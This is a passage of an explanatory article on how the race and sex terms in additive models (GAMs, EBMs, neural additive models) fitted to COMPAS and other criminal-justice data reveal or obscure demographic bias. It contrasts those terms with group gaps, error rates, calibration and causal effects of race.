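# Detecting demographic bias in criminal-justice prediction data with the shape plots of additive models

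## Risk scores, crime data and additive models

A recidivism risk score estimates the likelihood that a person who faces or has served a criminal sentence will offend again. In the United States, judges see these scores when they set bail and pass sentence, and parole boards and probation officers see them later. Each score comes from a statistical model fitted to the records of earlier defendants, which show what the authorities knew about each person at the time and whether the police arrested that person again.

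Arrest and imprisonment rates in the United States differ widely by race, and a model fitted to arrest records can unintentionally reproduce those differences in its scores. Researchers can look for this with an additive model, which predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each feature (any recorded fact about a person, such as age). Each contribution can be plotted on a graph. If the features include race, sex and age, their graphs show how much each one raises or lowers the predicted risk after the model has accounted for the other features.

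Most of this research concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score made by Northpointe, now Equivant, using a secret formula. *Machine bias*, by Farič and Bratko, reports that US courts still used COMPAS in 2025 and that it draws on 137 attributes of the defendant, not including race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. The news organization ProPublica, which made COMPAS notorious in 2016, found that courts used risk scores at every stage from setting bond amounts onward. It also alleged that COMPAS's errors fell unfairly on Black defendants, which Northpointe disputes.

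### The data sets

The COMPAS file that nearly everyone uses came from a public records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched the county's criminal records up to April 1, 2016. They matched scores to records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400.

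A person counted as a recidivist if they were arrested again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. Because the outcome is based on recorded arrests, it omits new offenses that led to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

ProPublica dropped people whose scores it could not match to a charge and people it had followed too briefly, leaving 6,172. Of these, 2,809 (45.5 percent) had a recorded outcome.

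| Group | People | Share of file |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| White | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% |
| Men | 4,997 | 81.0% |
| Women | 1,175 | 19.0% |

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fit their models to this version with six features: age, race, sex, number of prior offenses, charge degree (felony or misdemeanor) and length of stay in jail. Other studies filter the file differently. Farič and Bratko use 6,150 Black and white defendants. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) uses 5,334 and groups ages into three brackets. Small differences between published numbers may come solely from these choices.

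The file also contains too many recidivists. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people with no new arrest. ProPublica kept these people only if the county had screened them by April 1, 2014, early enough for two years of follow-up, but it kept people with a new arrest even if they were screened later, up to the end of 2014. This added 998 extra recidivists to the 7,214-person file that ProPublica used for its error rates and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The 6,172-person version is a subset of that file and has the same problem.

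*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) introduced two police data sets to the literature. The first is arrest data from 2012 to 2016, which the Chicago Police Department released. It underlies the department's "Strategic Subject List", which scored people on the chance that they would be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The release has 16 features. The department says that its score uses eight of them, and stresses that these do not include race or sex. The second data set contains records of stop-and-frisk in New York, the police practice of stopping pedestrians and patting them down. Tan and colleagues use 126,457 records from 2012, each with 40 features, to predict possession of a weapon.

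Each row of the Communities and Crime data, which the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes, describes a community rather than a person. The data cover 1,994 US communities and combine 1990 census figures with a survey of police departments and the FBI's crime counts for 1995. A model predicts violent crimes per 100,000 residents from more than a hundred features, including race as a percentage of the population. A graph for race fitted to these data therefore describes communities and can't support conclusions about individuals.

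### The additive model

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalized additive model, or GAM, in the 1980s. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value, and x₁ to x_K are the features. Each f is a function of one feature and is called that feature's term (or "shape function" in the literature). The constant β is the intercept, and the right-hand side is the score. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which it makes sense to add the terms. When the outcome is a number, such as a crime rate, g leaves the expected outcome unchanged.

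For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is the log odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and negative values mean less than half. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Adding 0.10 to the score multiplies the odds by about 1.105 whatever the starting score, but it raises the probability by about two and a half percentage points for someone near 50 percent and about half a point for someone at 5 percent.

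Logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every f is a straight line. An additive model can also fit curves. For example, risk can fall steeply through a person's twenties and then level off.

Different combinations of intercept and terms can give the same predictions. For example, raising the intercept from 5 to 8 while lowering one term by 1 everywhere and another by 2 leaves every prediction unchanged. To make the terms readable, the software shifts each one so that its average over the training data is zero and adds the amount it subtracted to the intercept. The intercept then equals the average score, as Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) point out in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, the source of this example.

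In the Broward data, that average should be near the log odds of the overall recidivism rate, which are −0.18 for a rate of 45.5 percent. Barenstein's correction reduces the rate to 36.2 percent, which would lower the average to about −0.57. The model's terms would hardly change if the surplus recidivists resembled the others in every feature, but the surplus probably includes a disproportionate number of people whom the police rearrested quickly.

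Because the race term is centered, a group's distance from zero on the graph depends partly on how many people are in the group, so the useful measure is the distance between groups. Suppose a model gave Black defendants a score 0.20 higher than everyone else, other features equal. Black defendants make up 51.4 percent of the file, so the centered term would put them at about +0.10 and everyone else at about −0.10. If they made up 10 percent, the same gap would appear as +0.18 and −0.02.

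### How the terms get their shapes

The formula leaves open how to find the functions, and there are three main ways.

The classical method uses splines, which are curves assembled from short pieces. The analyst places points, called knots, along the range of a feature. The model estimates the curve's height at each knot, and simple fixed functions, called basis functions, join neighboring knots with straight lines or smooth cubic arcs. A curve with many knots could fit noise in the data, so the fitting procedure penalizes roughness. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that adds up (θ₃ − 2θ₂ + θ₁)² over every run of three neighboring knot heights θ. Heights of 0, 1, 2 lie on a straight line and add nothing to the penalty, while heights of 0, 1, 0 add 4. The classical algorithm, backfitting, fits one term to whatever the other terms leave unexplained,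 moves on to the next, and keeps cycling until the terms stop changing. Race has no natural order, so the model estimates one number per category instead of a curve.

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build each term from many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits such as "younger than 23?". Hsiao and colleagues explain the procedure most clearly, and the description below uses their settings and the Broward base rate.

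1. Every defendant starts with the same score, −0.18, which is a predicted probability of 0.455.
2. The algorithm computes the errors: 0.545 for each person with a recorded outcome, −0.455 for each person without one.
3. It fits a tree with at most three end points to these errors, using age alone, multiplies the tree's output by 0.01 and adds the result to the scores.
4. It recomputes the errors and does the same with the next feature, until each of the six has had a turn.
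5. It repeats the round up to 5,000 times, and stops early once predictions on held-out people have failed to improve for 50 rounds.
6. All the trees for one feature add up to a single function, which the algorithm then centers.

Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters. The software also sorts continuous features into bins beforehand, so the graph of an EBM term looks like a staircase, as Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026) note in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*. It repeats the whole fit on many random subsamples and averages the results. The fixed rotation through the features is a design choice that can by itself change the graph for race, since ordinary boosting would instead pick the most useful feature at every step.

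*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) describes the neural additive model (NAM), which gives each feature its own small neural network. On the Broward data, each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. The score is the sum of the networks' outputs and a constant. Training compares the resulting probability with the recorded outcome and adjusts all the networks together. Two of the safeguards against overfitting also affect the graphs. A penalty on each network's output keeps its term near zero unless the data support a different value. Training also switches off whole networks at random, which tends to spread an effect over correlated features instead of concentrating it in one.

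Any of these models can also include pairwise terms, which are functions of two features. A pairwise term can capture, for example, prior offenses mattering more at one age than at another. The EBM algorithm finishes training the single-feature terms first. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors for every possible pair of features (15 pairs for six features), keeps the few pairs that reduce the error most, and trains their terms in rotation.

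*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) explains that pairwise terms make a model more accurate but harder to read. Each pairwise term belongs to two features jointly, so a prediction no longer splits into one amount per feature, and no single graph shows the whole effect of age or race. Someone looking for a race effect may find part of it in a heat map of race against age. Krúpová and colleagues add that a feature's own term can change when pairs containing that feature enter the model.

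### Reading a shape plot

A shape plot graphs one term of an additive model. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value, and the vertical axis shows its contribution to the score, in log odds when the outcome is yes or no. A reader can compute a prediction by hand by looking up the person's value on each plot and adding the contributions.

Take an invented defendant who is 22 years old and has no prior offenses.

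| Step | Contribution | Running score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.18 | −0.18 | 45.5% |
| Age | +0.60 | 0.42 | 60.3% |
| Prior offenses | −0.50 | −0.08 | 48.0% |
| Race | +0.10 | 0.02 | 50.5% |

The other three features contribute nothing for this defendant. Youth raises the prediction, the clean record cancels most of that increase, and the race term moves the prediction from 48.0 to 50.5 percent. The shift is small, but it would change the defendant's classification in a court that used a 50 percent threshold. The arithmetic is exact because, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, the plots are the model's actual computation, whereas many explanation methods for neural networks only approximate the network's computation.

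Good plots include two aids for judging how far to trust a given stretch of the curve. The first is a display of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues train an ensemble of 100 models and draw each one's curve as a thin, half-transparent line, so the lines spread apart where the models disagree. Tan and colleagues refit their model on many different splits of the data, measure how much the term varies at each feature value, and draw a 95 percent band of 1.96 standard errors on either side. This band is pointwise, meaning that the 95 percent applies to the contribution at a single feature value, such as age 50, and not to the whole curve at once.

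The second aid is data density, which Agarwal and colleagues show as shaded bars behind the curve, darker where there are more people. Tan and colleagues report that only 3 percent of people in the Broward file are between 18 and 20, and only 0.5 percent are over 70. The race plot's point for Native Americans is based on 11 people, or about 8 after the analyst sets aside 30 percent of the file for validation and testing.

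Sparse data can even reverse a curve. Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM to predict where an earthquake would make the ground slide sideways, and their plot showed very shallow groundwater lowering the risk, contrary to engineering knowledge. The training data included 21 sites with groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at only 2 of them.

A sudden dip in a shape plot can also come from how the data were prepared. In a hospital data set, Chang and colleagues found that predicted mortality dropped sharply where a blood-oxygen measure was exactly 332. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in missing values with the average, which was 332. The plot accurately showed the model and the data, but the drop reflected the healthier patients with missing measurements rather than an effect of blood oxygen.

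### Accuracy on the Broward data

The shape plots of an additive model are of little use if the model predicts badly, because they then describe a model that no one has reason to use. The usual measure of predictive performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a recorded outcome than to a randomly chosen person without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

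| Model | Chang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or other linear model | 0.727 | 0.73 | |
| Additive, splines | 0.743 | | |
| Additive, boosted trees (EBM or its forerunner) | 0.743 | 0.74 | |
| Additive, neural networks (NAM) | | | 0.737 |
| Boosted trees with pairwise terms | | 0.75 | |
| Boosted trees, three levels deep (XGBoost) | 0.745 | | |
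| Random forest | 0.674 | 0.73 | |

These figures are uncertain by roughly 0.01 to 0.03, so the differences among the better models are noise. The deeper trees, which can combine features freely, gain almost nothing over additive models. The random forest's poor score in Chang and colleagues' comparison probably reflects its settings, since Tan and colleagues got 0.73 with the same kind of model.

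Results on other data are mostly similar. Across 40 data sets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.919 for EBMs and 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost, two leading boosted-tree programs. Dimitriadis and colleagues' spline model, which includes pairs, ranks in the top third of more than 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 data sets. But the EBM did worse than XGBoost on the earthquake data, scoring 0.88 against 0.92, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their model did worse without its pairwise terms. As far as anyone can tell, additive models match other models on the Broward data because the six features about a defendant contain little that a sum would miss.

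The Broward data may contain little predictive information beyond age and prior offenses. Farič and Bratko compared the share of correct yes-or-no predictions across methods. Logistic regression got 67.2 percent right with six features and 66.5 percent with only age and prior offenses. Earlier studies had put COMPAS at 65.2 percent and lay people at about 67. An additive model of the Broward data is thus about as good as any rival, but with an AUC of 0.74 it still ranks roughly one in four pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender in the wrong order.

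## What the race term of an additive model measures

The race term is the difference in score between people of different races who are alike on every other feature in the model. Two such people share the intercept and all the other contributions, so subtracting one score from the other leaves f_race(1) − f_race(0), where 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. In a model without pairwise terms, this difference is the same whether both people are 20 with clean records or 50 with twelve prior offenses. In the six-feature Broward models, two people count as alike if they match on the five features other than race, even if one has a steady job and the other has none.

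The size of the term also depends on what the model predicts. In 2016 ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which is a simple additive model, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant medium or high risk instead of low. Its features were race, sex, three age brackets, prior offenses, charge degree and whether the police arrested the person again within two years. The race term was 0.477 higher in log odds for Black defendants than for white defendants, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high rating by 1.61.

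ProPublica reported the race term of 0.477 as Black defendants being 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. That percentage holds only for the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no new arrest. For him, the term raises the probability of a higher score from 17.9 to 25.9 percent. For a man under 25 with five prior offenses and otherwise the same record, it raises the probability from 75.5 to 83.3 percent, a relative increase of about 10 percent.

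Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish three ways a feature can matter. Changing it might change the outcome in the world, leaving it out might make predictions worse, or changing it in the input might change the prediction. The race term measures the third. It therefore differs from four other quantities that people call bias: the raw group gap, unequal error rates, miscalibration, and the causal effect of race.

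### The group gap

The group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, with no adjustment for anything. In an additive model it splits exactly into the race term and the contributions of the other features. A person's score is

S = β + f_race(r) + Σ_j f_j(x_j),

where r is the person's group and j runs over the other features. Averaging over everyone in group 1 gives β + f_race(1) + Σ_j (average of f_j in group 1), and group 0 has the matching expression. Subtracting removes the intercept:

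group gap = [f_race(1) − f_race(0)] + Σ_j [average of f_j in group 1 − average of f_j in group 0].

Centering the terms does not affect this result, because any constant added to a term cancels in the subtraction. The identity holds for scores, which are log odds in a yes-or-no model, but not for probabilities.

Take a linear score that an analyst has fitted by least squares to two groups of equal size. The outcome is a number, and apart from race the model has one feature, living in a certain neighborhood, which is true of 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0. The neighborhood coefficient is 0.5 and the race coefficient is 0.4. With the intercept set to zero, the scores are:

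| | Outside the neighborhood | In the neighborhood | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 |

The gap is 0.70. The race term accounts for 0.40 of it, and the neighborhood for 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30.

Least squares with an intercept and a race coefficient makes each group's average score equal its average recorded outcome. The 0.70 therefore comes from the data, and the race term is the part of it that the other features don't account for. Logistic regression also matches each group's average predicted probability to its average recorded outcome. EBMs and NAMs match these averages only approximately, because they stop training early or penalize large terms.

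Suppose that in another city the race coefficient is 0 and the neighborhood coefficient is 1.0, with the same residential pattern. The shape plot for race is flat, yet group 1 still scores 0.60 higher on average. With a race coefficient of 0.4 and a neighborhood coefficient of −0.5, the race plot shows a difference of 0.4, but the gap in average scores is only 0.10.

The Broward data contain a case where the term and the gap have opposite signs. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) reports that men are 6.3 percentage points more likely than women to score above 5 on COMPAS. But in ProPublica's logistic regression, which puts the cutoff at 4, the term for sex is 0.221 higher for women, meaning that women tend to score higher than men with the same age bracket, record, charge and recorded outcome.

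A flat race term does not show that a model treats groups equally. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, measure the contribution of race with SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features. They define demographic parity, the independence of score and race, as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for race. On COMPAS they found an average absolute contribution of 0.05 for race, against 0.01 after they shuffled the race labels, which shows that their model used race. But a contribution near zero would not have established parity, because in the second city above race contributes exactly zero and the gap is 0.60.

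Researchers disagree about whether the gap is itself a problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to justify the goal of labeling the same share of each group high-risk in recidivism prediction, and sets it aside. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, argue that predictions should be independent of race because arrest records are too racially skewed to show how much the groups really differ. Someone who accepts their argument needs to look at the whole gap, and the race plot shows only part of it.

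### Error rates and calibration

ProPublica's best-known evidence against COMPAS concerned its error rates. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as "high risk" and compared the labels with new arrests over two years. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS labeled high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it labeled low risk.

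| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| With a recorded outcome | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Recorded outcome among those labeled high risk | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe cited the last row in reply. Among defendants whom COMPAS labels high risk, about the same share of each race goes on to have a new arrest, so the label means much the same for both. Chouldechova calls this property predictive parity. Other critics pointed to calibration, which requires that among people with the same score, an equal share of each group has a recorded outcome. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race. It had predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

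The calibration is approximate. ProPublica found that Black defendants in every risk category were arrested again at somewhat higher rates than white defendants, so the scores slightly understated Black defendants' relative risk of arrest. Miscalibration by sex is much clearer. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women were arrested again within two years.

Barenstein found that ProPublica's surplus of recidivists shifts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Each error rate is calculated from people with the same recorded outcome, so adding more recidivists changes the false negative rate only if they differ from the recidivists already in the data.

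Both sides could be right about the numbers because the two standards conflict. Let p be the share of a group with a recorded outcome, PPV the share of its high-risk members with one, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova shows that these always satisfy

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose COMPAS had the same PPV of 61 percent and the same FNR of 37 percent for both races. With recorded rates of 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 43 and 26 percent. In the group with the higher recorded rate, a larger share of people get the high-risk label, which produces more false positives, and a smaller share have no new arrest, so the false positives make up a larger fraction of that share. An imperfect score can have the same PPV, FNR and false positive rate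 for both groups only if their recorded rates are equal.

The difference in error rates can lead to unequal penalties even when the label is equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who have no new arrest, the average penalties for the two groups then differ by the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates and with penalties of 1 and 11 months, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest.

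Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the appeal to different base rates, arguing that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Chouldechova's formula still holds, since it applies to whatever outcome the analyst uses. But their argument weakens Northpointe's defense, because a score calibrated to arrests may be miscalibrated to offenses.

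None of these measures determines the race term. Error rates compare people with the same recorded outcome and calibration compares people with the same score, while the race term compares people with the same features. COMPAS takes no race input, so race contributes nothing directly to its scores, but its false positive rates differ by 21 points. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that even a score based on age alone has error gaps like those of COMPAS. A score with a nonzero race term can also be well calibrated. The score in the running example matches the average recorded outcome in each group because it has a race coefficient of 0.4.

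### Reading the term as an effect of race

A race term shows what would happen if a defendant were of another race and all else stayed the same, but only if several assumptions hold.

Reading the race term as a causal effect assumes, among other things, that race can have a causal effect. Mase and colleagues cite a maxim of causal statistics, "no causation without manipulation", which means that a variable's effect has no clear meaning if nobody could change the variable even in principle. No experiment could assign a defendant a different race from birth and leave the rest of that person's life unchanged. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) avoids this difficulty by studying the effect of perceived race. An experimenter could change what a police officer or judge believes about a person's race, for example by altering a file. This question is answerable, but it covers only how officials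 respond.

Another premise is that race does not affect the other features. It may well affect prior arrests, if police watch one group more closely. *Technical Report* (2026), which applies a causal analysis to the COMPAS data, draws arrows from race to prior offenses and charge degree, and from these to recidivism. If that diagram is right, the race term of an additive model that includes both features measures, at best, only the part of race's effect that does not run through them.

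Controlling for prior arrests can completely hide discrimination. Suppose that everyone's offending stays constant from year to year, and that police make an arrest for half of the offenses by members of group 1 and a quarter of those by members of group 0. Someone with two arrests last year committed four offenses if they are in group 1 and eight if they are in group 0, and either way they will have two arrests again next year. A model can therefore predict arrests perfectly from prior arrests without using race. Its race term is zero, even though police are twice as likely to arrest a member of group 1 for a given offense. If both groups offend equally often, group 1 has twice as many arrests, and the whole gap appears in the term for prior arrests.

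The causal reading also requires that the model include every other circumstance that differs between the groups and affects the outcome. Omitting one can inflate the term. If the analyst in the running example drops the neighborhood and fits race alone, the race coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The 0.40 may also be inflated. If unemployment raises the outcome by 1.0 and is 40 percentage points more common in group 1, both inside and outside the neighborhood, adding it to the model would reduce the race coefficient to zero. Omitting a circumstance that lowers the outcome in group 1 would make the term too small.

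Rudin and colleagues tried to assemble the inputs to COMPAS from public Broward data but could obtain none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. Since COMPAS does not use race, any race term in a model of its scores must come from missing inputs like these or from a poor fit to the available inputs.

Age could cause such a poor fit. Rudin and colleagues argue that COMPAS scores depend on age along a curve and that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight line. ProPublica's published model uses three age brackets instead, but the objection still applies because the middle bracket puts 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds in the same group. Black defendants in the file tend to be younger than white defendants, so the race term can include part of the effect of age within a bracket. An additive model with a flexible age curve largely avoids this problem.

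Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. After they subtracted an estimated age curve from the scores, adding race to a boosted-tree model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. But race can add little predictive value when other features stand in for it, so this result doesn't establish that a race term would be small.

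### Causal studies of the COMPAS data

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to estimate the causal effect of race directly. Using data on 3,373 people from ProPublica's file on violent recidivism, they asked how COMPAS's ratings of Black defendants would change on average if those defendants were white. Since nobody can observe the same person as both Black and white, they matched each Black defendant with similar white defendants, weighted the matched data, and fitted a regression with race and the other features. Their estimate is the race coefficient of that regression, which is the race term of an additive model fitted to the weighted data.

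They paired people in four ways. Two of these use a caliper, a limit on how much two matched people may differ in their estimated probability of being Black given their other features.

| Matching method | Race coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 0.734 | 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbor with caliper | 0.251 | 0.257 |
| Mahalanobis distance with caliper | 0.331 | 0.253 |
| Full matching | 0.624 | 0.005 |

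Khademi and Honavar prefer full matching, which kept the most people and balanced the groups best. Its coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.87 for a prediction of recidivism. They conclude that there is strong evidence of racial bias, and they suggest that the caliper methods failed to detect it because they discarded informative people. Their counts don't support that explanation well, since all four methods kept 1,893 Black defendants and both caliper methods kept more white defendants than plain nearest-neighbor matching did. All the estimates are positive, but half of them are compatible with no effect.

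The causal interpretation assumes that no unmeasured factor both influences the score and differs by race among matched people. Khademi and Honavar tested how badly this assumption could fail, and they report that the full-matching result stays significant until a hidden factor makes one matched person's odds of being Black 5.5 times the other's. Segregation can produce a larger ratio. In the running example, the odds of belonging to group 1 are 4 to 1 inside the neighborhood and 1 to 4 outside, a ratio of 16. They also report large margins for the two caliper estimates, but these are hard to interpret because those estimates weren't significant to begin with.

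Matching gives nearly the same estimate as ordinary regression. ProPublica's logistic model of the violence score had a coefficient of 0.659 for Black defendants, close to the 0.624 from full matching. Both methods compare people with similar recorded features and leave out most of the COMPAS questionnaire. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also use causal methods on these data and conclude that race "actually causes higher risk scores", which requires the same assumptions.

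Different assumptions give a very different result from the same data. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm that infers possible causal diagrams from patterns in the data, then ruled out arrows they considered impossible, such as one from prior offenses to race. The diagram they chose has no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, so the effect of race is zero by construction. They attribute the whole racial difference in the chance of a score above 5, which they estimate at 23 to 28 percentage points, to unmeasured causes shared by race and the score. They call this difference spurious but still consider it unfair, because those causes are not fully known and may include things like a defendant's zip code.

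The diagrams differ on basic points. *Technical Report* treats age and race as separate starting points, whereas in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) race influences age, prior offenses and charge degree. The 2026 paper divides the difference in recidivism between white and nonwhite defendants into pathways, but explicitly declines to call the result a causal effect of race. The race term of an additive model calls for the same caution, because the data alone do not show which diagram is right.

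### When the recorded race is wrong

All of these comparisons take the race column of the data as given. In the Broward file, race is the Sheriff's Office's classification, which puts each person in a single category, so a person who is both Black and Hispanic is labeled as only one of the two.

Errors in such labels blend the groups' effects. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive the result for a regression with race as its only feature. The expected coefficient for recorded group j is

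Σ_k (number of people from true group k recorded as j) × β_k / (total number recorded as j),

where β_k is the true coefficient of group k. Each recorded group thus gets an average of the true groups' effects, weighted by who ended up in it.

In the running example, the true group averages are 0.80 and 0.10. Suppose a clerk records the wrong group for a random tenth of each group. Recorded group 1 then averages 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73, recorded group 0 averages 0.17, and the gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56. Refitting the model with both features shrinks the race coefficient proportionally more, from 0.40 to about 0.27, and raises the neighborhood coefficient from 0.50 to about 0.61. Neighborhood carries information about a person's true group that the faulty label has lost, so part of the race effect moves into the neighborhood term.

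Random errors like these shrink the measured difference between groups, but systematic errors can enlarge it. Xin and colleagues linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. They then replaced the reported race with a guess based on each voter's name and address, a common method when companies have no data on race. Of the voters this method labeled Black, 73.9 percent had reported being Black.

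By reported race, Black voters' monthly premiums averaged $2.66 more than white voters'. If the guessed labels had only blended the groups, the difference would have shrunk to $1.71, but it rose to $3.42. Both the method's errors and the premiums varied by location. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the zip code, the difference was still too large with the guessed labels ($2.27, against $1.74 by reported race). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the unadjusted differences were smaller with the guessed labels than by reported race.

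The sheriff's labels don't come from a formula of this kind, but their errors could also vary with geography or type of charge, and then the race term could be off in either direction. Whether a label counts as an error depends on the research question. In a study of how officials treat people they perceive as Black, the sheriff's classification may be a better measure than the defendant's own description.

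## Racial and sex differences found in models of re-arrest

The best-known shape plot for race comes from the Broward County data. Agarwal and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 neural additive models to predict the recorded outcome, and the race term was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants. The data include thousands of Black and white defendants but only 31 Asian defendants. Because training penalizes large terms, the plotted differences are probably somewhat smaller than an unpenalized model would give.

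Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model and the data may both be racially biased, and they recommend deleting the race term after training. The model gives different scores to people who differ only in race, which is enough to support the first conclusion. Showing that the data are biased takes much more argument, because shape plots don't show why a model learned what it did, as Agarwal and colleagues warn when discussing hospital data in the same paper.

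### Separate terms for men and women

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version that treats predictions for men and women as two separate tasks. Each feature has several small networks, and the model learns one weighted sum of their outputs for men and another for women. Each sex therefore has its own curve for every feature and its own constant. Sharing the networks matters because the dataset has only 1,175 women, which is few for training a separate model.

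The men's race plot looks like the plot for everyone, as expected, because men make up 81 percent of the data. Race's contribution to predicted risk is lower for Black women than for Black men, and higher for white and Hispanic women than for white and Hispanic men, so the gap in this contribution between Black and white defendants is smaller among women. A white woman's total predicted risk may still be lower than a white man's, because it also depends on the other features. Charge degree matters almost twice as much for women as for men. The other plots are similar for both sexes.

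The separate terms barely improve the predictions. The figures below are AUCs, with the standard deviation across five test portions of the data.

| Defendants tested | Same terms for both sexes | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.716 ± 0.026 | 0.723 ± 0.019 |
| Men | 0.735 ± 0.009 | 0.737 ± 0.009 |
| Combined | 0.737 ± 0.010 | 0.739 ± 0.010 |

Every improvement is smaller than the spread, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the race terms really differ by sex. The method works when the tasks differ clearly. Agarwal and colleagues invented six prediction tasks that shared two functions and differed in a third. Joint training reduced the average error by 34 percent and beat separate training in 119 of 120 comparisons.

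The evidence on Hispanic women is especially limited. The file includes only about 96 of them, if Hispanic people make up the same share of the women as of the whole file.

### When one race term averages several

If the effect of race differs by sex or age, a model without pairwise terms reports something close to an average.

Suppose 80 percent of defendants are men, and both sexes have the same racial mix. Being in group 1 raises the score by 0.30 for men and lowers it by 0.10 for women. A linear score fitted by least squares, with one coefficient for race and one for sex, then has a race coefficient of 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22. This coefficient is too low for men and has the wrong sign for women.

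Opposite effects can also cancel completely. Suppose half the defendants are under 30, and being in group 1 raises risk by 0.30 for those defendants and lowers it by 0.30 for the rest. The race plot is then flat, even though race predicts the outcome in both age groups. Adding a pairwise term for race and age or fitting a separate model to each age group would reveal the pattern, but an analyst has to suspect that the effect of race depends on age before trying either.

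Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe a method called GADGET that searches for such groups automatically. It works on any trained model:

1. For each person, it changes one feature while holding the others fixed, and records how the prediction moves. This gives one curve per person and feature.
2. It looks for the yes-or-no question, such as "older than 32?", that divides the population into two parts within which the curves are most alike.
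3. It repeats this within each part until further splits gain little.
4. It averages the curves within each final region.

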